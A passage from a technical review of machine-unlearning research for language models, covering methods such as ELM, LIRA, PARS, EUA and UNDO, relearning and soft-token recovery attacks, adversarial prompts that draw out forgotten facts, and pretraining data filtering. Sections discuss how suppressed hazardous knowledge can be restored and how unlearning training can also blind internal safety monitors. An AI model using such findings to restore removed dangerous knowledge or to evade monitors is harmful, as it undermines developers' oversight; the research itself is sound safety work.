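
That is suggestive, but Elton John and David Furnish entered their civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never seen the article might also have produced that year. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run their decoders on a model trained without the forget set. For Llama 2 7B, each decoder has more than 100 million weights and trains on most of the forgotten answers, while the model's own output matrix gets no such training. Some of the gap between the decoder's results and the model's may therefore come from what the decoder learned. The news results are also rough, since 20% of 100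 questions is only 20.

Reisizadeh and colleagues show, as Yong and colleagues do for image classifiers, that R can hold content that the output does not reveal. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the softmax. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, W has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and R is (a, b). The logits are a + b and −a + b, so the probabilities depend only on a. The answer to a forbidden question could be stored in b, and a decoder with a different matrix could read it.

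Their theorem puts bounds on this effect. Let v be a direction in R, and S the forbidden content. Let μ be the average position along v for each value of S. If a unit step along v changes all the logits by the same amount, give or take ε, then

information about S in the output ≤ ε² Var(μ)

information about S in R ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

N(μ) measures how spread out μ is, and τ² is the variance of random noise along v. Only the first bound depends on W, so the output can contain nothing about S while R contains a lot. The proof relies on the noise being independent of the text, which is not the case in a network with fixed weights, because there the text determines R exactly. The two-token example does not need this assumption. Neither the proof nor the example shows that unlearned models store content this way. If a decoder recovers the content at layer 28, the output matrix may not be passing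 it to the output, or layers 29 to 31 may be removing it.

### ELM: the original model as classifier

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, train a model's outputs, using the unedited model as the classifier. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), relies on the fact that a language model can implicitly judge whether an expert or a novice wrote a text. By Bayes' rule, the odds depend on how probable the text is after a prefix such as "written by a novice" (c₊) compared with "written by a specialist in bioweapons" (c₋). ELM trains the model to match this target for each next token x:

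P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | c₊) / P(x | c₋))^η

Suppose the original model gives a technical term a probability of 60% and a vague word 40%. The novice prefix changes these to 30% and 70%, and the expert prefix changes them to 90% and 10%. With η = 1, the technical term's weight is 0.6 × 30/90 = 0.2 and the vague word's is 0.4 × 70/10 = 2.8, so the term's probability falls to about 7%. Gandikota and colleagues used η = 500. At that value, if one token's novice-to-expert ratio is 1% higher than another's, its weight is multiplied by about 145 relative to the other's.

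A second loss keeps the model's predictions unchanged on other text. Smaller models also needed a third loss for fluency, because without it they wrote gibberish about the erased subject. Training changes only a small adapter on early layers, such as layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B.

ELM's classifier is a copy of the original model that stays fixed during editing, so the two networks don't compete. It classifies whether text sounds like an expert wrote it, and a model can stop sounding like an expert while keeping the expert knowledge.

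The table gives accuracy in percent on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
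| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 |

Erasing Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B Chat was less complete. Accuracy on questions about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, though RMU lowered it only to 51.0%.

Gandikota and colleagues also trained linear probes on every layer of Zephyr-7B to answer the multiple-choice questions, and the probes did little better than guessing. ELM had used a language model's judgement of written passages to change the outputs, while the probes used hidden layers to answer exam questions. This difference makes the result stronger evidence of removal than a test that repeated the training objective. However, RMU passed the same test, and Reisizadeh and colleagues later recovered hazardous biology from a model unlearned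 with RMU. They did not try their decoders on ELM, so it may have the same weakness.

Within 200 steps, an automated search found a string of characters that made the original model answer a dangerous question, but it found none for the ELM model in 5,000 steps. Further training on the forget set raised the ELM model's biology accuracy from 29.7% to 42.2%, still well below the original model's 64.4%. Gandikota and colleagues warn that models "could retain harmful knowledge that is undetected by our metrics".

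The edited model still recognises forbidden subjects. Part of its fluency training teaches it to call such a subject harmful and suggest another. When asked about two families of viruses, it wrote, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". A discriminator could easily learn to spot such replies.

### LIRA: a classifier that reads the question

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, try to change how a model represents a forbidden question before it starts to answer. Their main method, LIRA, trains on pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and also works against jailbreaks and hidden triggers. Such pairs are hard to write for unlearning because it is unclear how a model without the forbidden knowledge would have responded, so Easley and Farquhar made a version that uses a classifier.

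Write g for the layers up to about two thirds of the way through the model, and c for the classifier. Each round has two steps:

1. Train c to tell forbidden questions from benign ones by their representations in g, until its loss is low.
2. Freeze c and update the model's middle layers once to reduce λ₁ · mean c(g(m)) + λ₂ · mean KL(original(b) ‖ edited(b)).

Here m is a forbidden question, b is a benign example, and the second term penalises changes in the model's predictions on benign material.

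The classifier is unusually powerful. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and for cybersecurity the training changes only layers 9 to 24. The classifier reads layer 24 and has 14 layers of its own. These start as copies of Gemma's layers 25 to 38, so the classifier is very similar to the part of the model that would have to use the information.

Easley and Farquhar found that this alternation worked better than gradient reversal, which trains both networks in the same step, though they report no figures for the comparison. They suggest that the size of the gradients explains the difference. If the classifier gives a forbidden question a probability d of being forbidden, the logistic loss has a gradient of size 1 − d with respect to the classifier's raw score. The gradient is 0.5 at d = 0.5 but 0.01 at d = 0.99. A small gradient suits the classifier, which has little left to learn from an obvious case,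 but gradient reversal passes the same weak signal to the encoder, which most needs to change those cases.

This explanation fits LIRA only if the model is trained to lower the classifier's raw score, which always has a gradient of 1 with respect to itself. The paper's pseudocode does this, but its main text describes the loss as the probability d. The gradient of d with respect to the raw score is d(1 − d), about 0.01 at d = 0.99, so that loss would be no better than gradient reversal. LIRA also retrains its classifier before every update of the model, which may matter just as much, since a discriminator trained by gradient reversal can fail just by lagging behind the model.

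On questions about offensive cybersecurity, LIRA lowered Gemma's accuracy from 58% to 37%. Easley and Farquhar checked 128 of the questions and judged 20 harmless, such as one about which command changes a file's permissions. They estimated that a model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would score between 30% and 37%. Training stopped when accuracy fell below 38%, so the final score partly reflects the stopping rule. More impressively, the model's predictions on benign computing questions and its MMLU score hardly got worse.

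RMU lowered accuracy slightly more than LIRA (24.0 percentage points compared with 21.2), but the RMU model's answers often contained nonsense. The average loss on correct answers to forbidden questions rose by 1.7 with RMU and by 5.4 with LIRA. If loss is measured in nats, as is usual, a rise of 5.4 makes each token of the correct answer about 220 times less likely on average. A fluent writer who knew nothing about hacking would still predict most of the ordinary words in an answer, so LIRA probably changed how the model answers as well as what it knows.

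Easley and Farquhar also tested LIRA on TOFU. They first found that Gemma could answer well over 63% of their multiple-choice questions before it had learned anything about the invented authors, because the wording gave many answers away. After they removed those questions, LIRA lowered accuracy on the rest by 19.8 points. The decoder experiments needed the same kind of check.

A chart in the paper shows the representations of forbidden and benign questions overlapping almost completely after LIRA, but it plots them along the direction that best separated the two groups before training. That direction no longer separates them, but a fresh classifier might find another that does, as in the INLP experiments. Easley and Farquhar do not report training a fresh classifier on the finished model.

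The training procedure, as described, suggests that a classifier could still tell forbidden questions from benign ones until the last update. Each round begins only after the retrained classifier has reached a low loss, and training ends when multiple-choice accuracy is low enough, whether or not the classifier still works. The loss of accuracy is real, but the procedure did not require the classifier to fail.

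Even if the classifier failed completely, that would not show that the knowledge was gone, because the classifier reads only the representations of the question. While the model writes its answer, layers 9 to 24 also process the answer's tokens, and at those positions they can draw directly on earlier representations of the question. Information could therefore reach the answer without passing through the representations the classifier reads. Easley and Farquhar say they cannot guarantee the knowledge is "fully removed from the model, rather than rendered inexpressible".

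### PARS: training against the decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned their decoders into a training method called PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). It minimises

L_forget + α L_retain − (β/k) Σ L_ℓ(φ_ℓ*)

The first term is NPO's loss and the second is the ordinary loss on the retain set. L_ℓ is the loss of a decoder attached to layer ℓ when it predicts the forbidden text, and φ_ℓ* is the best decoder for that layer. The sum runs over k chosen layers. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss of even the best decoders.

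PARS used layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of Llama 3.2 1B for TOFU, and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama 2 7B for MUSE-News. It added about two hours to training on each benchmark.

The table gives MUSE-News results on scales up to 100. "Articles" measures word-for-word reproduction, and "64 samples" measures how much forgotten content appears when the model's answers are sampled repeatedly. The columns marked "retrained" show scores after 75 steps of training on part of the forget set.

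| Method | Articles | Questions | 64 samples | Articles, retrained | Questions, retrained | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | – | – | 55.2 |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 53.4 | 93.2 | 73.2 | 57.1 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 92.0 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 40.3 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 26.8 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

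PARS does about as well as NPO and SAM at first, but further training reverses less of its forgetting. After that training, its scores are 35% lower than SAM's for the articles and 10% lower for the questions. The paper's text claims 61% and 19%, which its table does not support. It also claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, where the score for correct answers fell from 26.7 to 13.0. After further training on TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4.

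On the question about the stag party, a new decoder at layer 28 failed to recover the answer from the PARS model, producing "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead. This is some evidence that the decoders used in training had not merely lagged behind the model. But the test is weak, because PARS had trained against the same kind of decoder, on the same layer, with material from the same forget set. All of these decoders are also linear apart from the final softmax, so they could miss content stored as in the (a, az) example. A decoder with a hidden layer, attached to a layer that PARS had not trained on, would be a harder test.

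The sampling and further-training tests resemble the training objective less, so they are better evidence. They suggest that PARS removes or damages more of the content than NPO does, but not that the content is gone. With 64 samples, the model still scored 80.6, although without a comparison to a model that never saw the news articles, it is unclear how much of that score came from lucky guesses.

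On TOFU, PARS also had a very strange score on a membership test. The test measures how far the least expected tokens in a text fall below the average for the vocabulary, in standard deviations of the log-probability. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better. But a model never trained on text about the authors would presumably assign only mildly low probabilities to the least expected tokens in such ordinary sentences, so a score of −104.6 would immediately reveal which texts had been forgotten.

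### Keeping forbidden questions separable

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, argue for erasing forbidden knowledge while keeping the model able to recognise forbidden questions, so that it can decline them politely. They criticise the two usual approaches. Methods that suppress particular answers do not control what the model says instead, which is often gibberish or a made-up answer stated confidently. Methods that only detect and refuse forbidden questions leave the knowledge in place for anyone who gets past the refusal.

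They measure whether a model has an answer by its "energy", calculated from the logits z:

E = −log Σ exp(z_v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The energy is low if some logits are high, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model has a definite answer. Their method, EUA, adds penalties to the ordinary loss on the retain set. One penalty applies when the energy on forbidden text is below a limit m_u, and the other when the energy on retained text is above a limit m_r:

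max(m_u − E, 0)² for forbidden text, and max(E − m_r, 0)² for retained text

The limits come from the original model's logits. After training, the system averages the five highest energies in an answer and replaces the answer with a refusal if the average is above a threshold.

In one experiment on TOFU with Llama 3.2 3B, the threshold corresponded to an energy of −20.6. The lowest energy for any forgotten question was −15.6 and the highest for any retained question was −23.9, so the two groups did not overlap. With Llama 3.1 8B, EUA detected 100% of the forgotten questions, while methods based on instructions or filters detected between 71% and 97%.

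However, energy is a doubtful measure of knowledge. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits (5, 1, 1). The first token has a probability of 96%, and the energy is about −5.0. Subtracting 3 from every logit raises the energy to −2.0 without changing any probability. This is slightly higher than the energy of −2.1 for logits (1, 1, 1), which make all three tokens equally likely. A model could therefore satisfy the penalty on forbidden text by lowering all its logits by the same amount, and still give the same answers. The same kind of shift makes a direction invisible in the theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues.

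EUA did change the models' answers. On TOFU, it raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on a combined measure of erasure from 0.16 to 9.48 out of 10. On the hazardous-knowledge questions, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 25.7% for biology and 27.4% for cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 52.6%.

The detection test used the same energy score as the training, on questions from the forget set, so the 100% result is weak evidence of how well the method detects new forbidden questions. Yang and colleagues also tried French translations and two jailbreak prompts, and erasure scores barely changed, but none of these attacks was designed to lower the energy. The quality scores for EUA's refusals also warrant some caution, because the grading instructions reserved the highest relevance marks for responses that refuse and refer to the question, as EUA's templates do.

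Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the refusal step, so the erasure has to work without it. One epoch of training on forgotten books raised EUA's score for word-for-word reproduction from 0 to 13.2, while the best competing method's score rose from 0 to 28.4. PARS showed its advantage on a different benchmark, so we can't tell from these results which of the two designs erases more. But a model can evidently resist relearning better than older methods do without making forbidden questions indistinguishable.

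### The cost of indistinguishability

A model cannot selectively refuse questions that it cannot tell apart, and the total variation distance shows how strict this limit is. Suppose the model decides whether to refuse using only the representations at one layer. Let p be their distribution for forbidden questions and q their distribution for benign ones. If A is the set of representations that lead to a refusal, then

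p(A) − q(A) ≤ TV(p, q)

If the best possible classifier has 56% accuracy, the total variation distance is 0.12, so a model that refuses 1% of benign questions can refuse at most 13% of forbidden ones. If the best possible classifier has 50% accuracy, the model must refuse both kinds of question at the same rate.

The same limit applies to a monitor, a separate classifier that reads the model's internal states to warn the developer about dangerous requests. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would miss at least 87% of the forbidden questions in this example. Training a model to defeat a discriminator at some layer also trains it to defeat a monitor at that layer.

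If the knowledge were really gone, the model would have nothing left to refuse, but the developer would still lose a way to notice that somebody keeps asking about weapons, and the user might get an invented answer instead of a refusal. If some knowledge remains, the developer has weakened the refusals and monitors that would otherwise guard it.

Some of this loss is avoidable, because a monitor can read the question itself or an earlier layer. In the cybersecurity experiment, LIRA did not alter Gemma's layers before layer 9, so a monitor placed there would work as well as before. The model's own refusal is harder to preserve, because it depends on later layers that process the altered representations, unless the information reaches those layers through the answer's tokens.

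The conflict also depends on what the training is meant to hide. LIRA's classifier tests whether a question is forbidden, which is exactly the information a refusal requires. PARS's decoders target the content of the forbidden text, so a PARS model could in principle lose the answer to a question and still recognise the question as forbidden. PARS's extreme membership score suggests that forbidden text remains very easy to recognise. An ideal model of this kind would give every forbidden question the same representation, clearly different from those of benign questions. A discriminator could then identify every forbidden question, but no decoder could recover from that representation which question was asked or its answer.

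## Relearning tests and models that never saw the content

A relearning test gives the same brief training to an unlearned model and to a model that never saw the forbidden content. It is the closest available test of whether the content is gone from the weights. Training adjusts all the weights at once, so it can exploit leftover structure in any layer and in almost any form, whereas a probe reads one layer in one way.

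A tiny network shows why identical outputs do not imply equal relearning speeds. Suppose it multiplies its input x by a weight a and the result by a weight b, so its output is abx. An unlearned version has a = 1 and b = 0. It still computes x in the middle, but the last weight blocks it. A version that never learned the task has a = 0.01 and b = 0. Both output zero for every input, so no discriminator could tell their outputs apart. Now train both to output x, with x = 1 as the only example and half the squared error as the loss. With a step size of 0.1, each step makes the changes

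a ← a + 0.1 (1 − ab) b  and  b ← b + 0.1 (1 − ab) a

The unlearned network's output passes one half after 6 steps, while the other network's takes about 56. A linear probe on the middle value would not detect this difference, because it could recover x perfectly from 0.01x by multiplying by 100.

### Matching a model that never learned

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained an "oracle" model without the forbidden data and used its outputs as the target for unlearning. This is an advantage developers don't have in practice, where they normally have to guess how such a model would respond.

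In one version of the experiment, the forbidden ability was Korean. A reference model with about 100 million weights trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design trained only on the English. In the other version, the models had about 300 million weights and the forbidden ability was multiplication and division. The reference model trained on all four arithmetic operations mixed with English text, and the oracle trained on more English text in place of the forbidden problems.

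Lee and colleagues then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs. One started as a copy of the reference model, so it already had the forbidden ability. The other had the same design but started from random weights. Both trained on permitted and forbidden material to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the oracle's probability that the next token is v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation.

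Both students' divergence from the oracle fell towards zero, so they behaved almost exactly like it, even on forbidden material. The researchers then trained the oracle and both students on the forbidden material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the Korean version and 2 million in the arithmetic one. They did this with ten learning rates and tested the models every five steps. At each test, they took the result from the learning rate that had produced the most recovery.

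The student that started from random weights and the oracle both relearned the forbidden ability slowly, and their relearning curves stayed close together. The student that started as the reference model relearned it much faster, in both versions and at every learning rate.

The two students had the same design, the same teacher and nearly the same outputs. They differed in their starting weights, so the faster student's advantage must come from its earlier training. Some of that advantage might come from having trained for longer. A control with two rounds of permitted training could test this. But more training on English and addition seems unlikely to explain such a large lead in Korean and division.

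This is a stricter test of output matching than a discriminator's failure. A small KL divergence limits the total variation distance to at most √(KL/2), whereas one classifier's score of 50% sets no such limit. If the divergence for a predicted token were 0.0002, for example, no classifier seeing only that token could identify which model produced it with more than 50.5% accuracy. The target was also better than a benign anchor, since the student copied a model that lacked the ability. The student passed the output part of the retraining comparison almost perfectly, but the ability was still easy to restore.

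The experiment did not match hidden layers, so its results apply directly to discriminators that operate on outputs, but only indirectly to methods such as SURE and LIRA, whose discriminators operate on representations.

### Starting again from random weights

Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the distillation with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They made these teachers with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads forbidden text.

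MaxEnt suppressed the targeted abilities very well in the models' outputs, but the models relearned them quickly, as did those made with the other two methods. The loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 that comes from giving each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens equal probability, while the loss on English barely changed. In the arithmetic version, accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

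Randomly initialized students distilled from these models relearned the forbidden content much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The slowdown was smallest for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still solved about 7% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones. This fits the idea that a new student learns what its teacher's outputs show and little else.

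The new student needs as many training steps as the original model did. What the method saves is labelling, because the unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document. To save computation as well, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

student = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

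The number α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the student until it regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on permitted tasks. A higher α slowed relearning, but the repair required more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took.

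UNDO worked less well when used to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained Google model. It still slowed relearning, but other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. With α at 0.25, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, which had worked for the small models, it fell to 25%, the same as guessing. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used 300 million tokens, about 0.015% of Gemma's original training.

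In the personal essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper's first author goes further. He suspects that no method using little compute will robustly remove an ability from a finished model, because the same weights support many abilities. If he is right, robust removal would require severe damage to the weights, though such damage would not guarantee it.

Work on where models store facts suggests a possible exception. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, and let the texts about a group change only those weights, so they knew where the models had stored details such as phone numbers. Current unlearning methods stopped the models from giving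 the details but located the relevant weights poorly, and attacks brought the details back. When the researchers supplied the correct locations, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details and resisted the attacks.

It therefore seems possible to remove content with little compute if it sits in known weights. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights hold the content, and it may not be confined to a small share of them.

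### Bringing knowledge out or putting it in

A relearning test trains a model on forbidden material, so the model might learn the answers during the test. Attacks that don't change the weights can have the same problem, as with the optimised vectors for image models. The equivalent attack on a language model adds soft tokens to the prompt. These are vectors that researchers adjust until the model produces a chosen answer.

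In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried these attacks on models that had never trained on TOFU's invented authors, models that had, and models that had unlearned them. The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed to produce an answer.

| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
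| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the numbers varied so much from prompt to prompt that the test could have missed a small real difference. Still, if the attack succeeds on a model that never had the knowledge, it cannot be recovering forgotten knowledge from that model.

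The attack could even make a model produce random strings. One soft token was enough for 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. In these models, a soft token is a list of 4,096 numbers. A string of 150 characters drawn from 94 symbols contains only about 1,000 bits, so the soft token itself has ample room for the answer.

This finding discredits only recovery tests that have no control. Lee and colleagues gave the oracle the same training as the students, so the oracle's curve would also reflect anything learned from that training. Only the gap between the curves is evidence of retained ability. The relearning scores for PARS, by contrast, were reported without a comparison to a model that had never seen the content.

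### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Another safeguard is to train on some of the forbidden facts and test the model on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, based such a test on a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning method. U has removed the answer if

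I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is Shannon's mutual information. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Their recovery rate was

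accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They mostly used Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Ren and colleagues classify GradDiff as intended to remove knowledge and the other two as intended to suppress it, but the recovery rate was high for both types.

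The recovery rate is somewhat higher than the share of knowledge that survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a model that guessed at random would have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean that about four fifths of the original model's accuracy above chance had returned.

Deeb and Roger also gave invented people random birth years, so no year could be inferred from other facts. A model that had never trained on these people scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birth years after training on the others. Guessing would score about 25%, so training on some birth years taught the model little or nothing about the rest.

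These birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training, were also harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored about 90%, a model that had never seen the birthdays would have a recovery rate similar to that of those two methods, so they may really have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short round of training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach invented facts this way, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

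Failing to recover content does not prove that it was removed, either. If a method hid each fact through a separate mechanism, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. To test this, Deeb and Roger made a model hide some birthdays while retaining others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test worked in this case, but it needs independent facts, so it is hard to apply to a general skill such as programming.

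### Shallow circuits that suppress answers

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why training on some forgotten facts restores others. They suggest that unlearning adds an "inhibitor", a shallow circuit that suppresses answers on a subject but leaves the knowledge intact. If one inhibitor covers all the facts, training that disables it for a few also disables it for the rest.

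Their method tries to create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into parts A, B and C and works in three stages:

1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while training it to keep C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The stages should leave one inhibitor for A, one for A and B, and one for everything. Relearning C should disable only the last, so A stays suppressed. Relearning A should disable all three and restore the rest.

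The researchers first tried a version with two parts, A and B, on a simple model that classifies points in a plane. Relearning B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A after layered unlearning brought accuracy on B back to 96%, as the hypothesis predicts.

They then applied the three-part version to Zephyr-7B, using hazardous-knowledge questions and RMU as the underlying method. The table shows percentage accuracy on the tested part after the model relearned another part from multiple-choice questions or raw text. Guessing would score 25%.

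| Relearned part | Tested part | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

The one-way protection fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has identified the inhibitors in Zephyr. In a one-layer language model with a three-token vocabulary, Qian and colleagues transferred nearly all of the resistance by moving the attention weights from a layered model into an ordinarily unlearned one.

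A low score after one kind of retraining is not enough to show that content is absent. After retraining on questions about C, accuracy on part A was only 26%, which by itself would suggest that A was completely gone, but retraining on raw text about B raised it to 44%. Some of that increase may be new learning, since A and B cover related subjects. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen either part would show how much.

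Prompts alone can also bring answers back. *K-Bench* (2026) observes that, for weight-editing methods, a model's answers to held-out questions are taken as sufficient evidence of what it still knows. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods on TOFU in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. Several produced models whose answers to plain questions were close to those of a model trained without the forgotten authors, yet adversarial prompts drew out forgotten information in 73–84% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning. These rates are approximate because an automated judge counted even partial leaks and agreed with a human check in only seven of ten cases.

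### Filtering the pretraining data

Leaving forbidden text out of pretraining produces a model that never saw it, if the filter works. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) did this at a much larger scale than the oracle experiments. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

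The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The strong version of the filter removed every document with two or more. A weaker version did the same in the main phase of pretraining, but in the final phase it sent these documents to a classifier, which kept some of them. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

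The usual multiple-choice questions were a poor test of ignorance, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and their abilities in other subjects did not decline.

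The filtered models did better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. A method called circuit breaking suppressed the answers more effectively than filtering did. It trains a finished model so that its representations of forbidden text point in directions unrelated to the original ones.

The ranking of the methods reversed when the researchers trained the models further on text about the forbidden subject. Existing safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, while the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

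O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect obtaining good training material to be the greater obstacle. The questions and texts for the hazardous-knowledge benchmark cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information.

Another attack, which changes the model's hidden states but not its weights, raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. It did not work when the options were hidden, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This recovery test, too, may have added something the models did not have before.

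### What filtering does not prevent

A model that never learned certain facts can still use them when they are supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models, like the unfiltered model, answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

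Filtering also works poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language. Other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from the training data of smaller models, and sometimes found that the filtered models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones after both had received safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

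They also added false documents about biological threats to the final phase of training, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the forbidden questions. They suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

### Released models

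O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several major developers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. In these statements, none of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, and how, or of how they had evaluated the result. An outsider therefore could not tell from them whether a released model lacked particular content or how hard that content would be to restore.

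O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models alongside the unfiltered one, so other researchers can run the relearning comparison themselves. They kept the removed documents private as a precaution. The models are research tools and perform worse than other open models of similar size.
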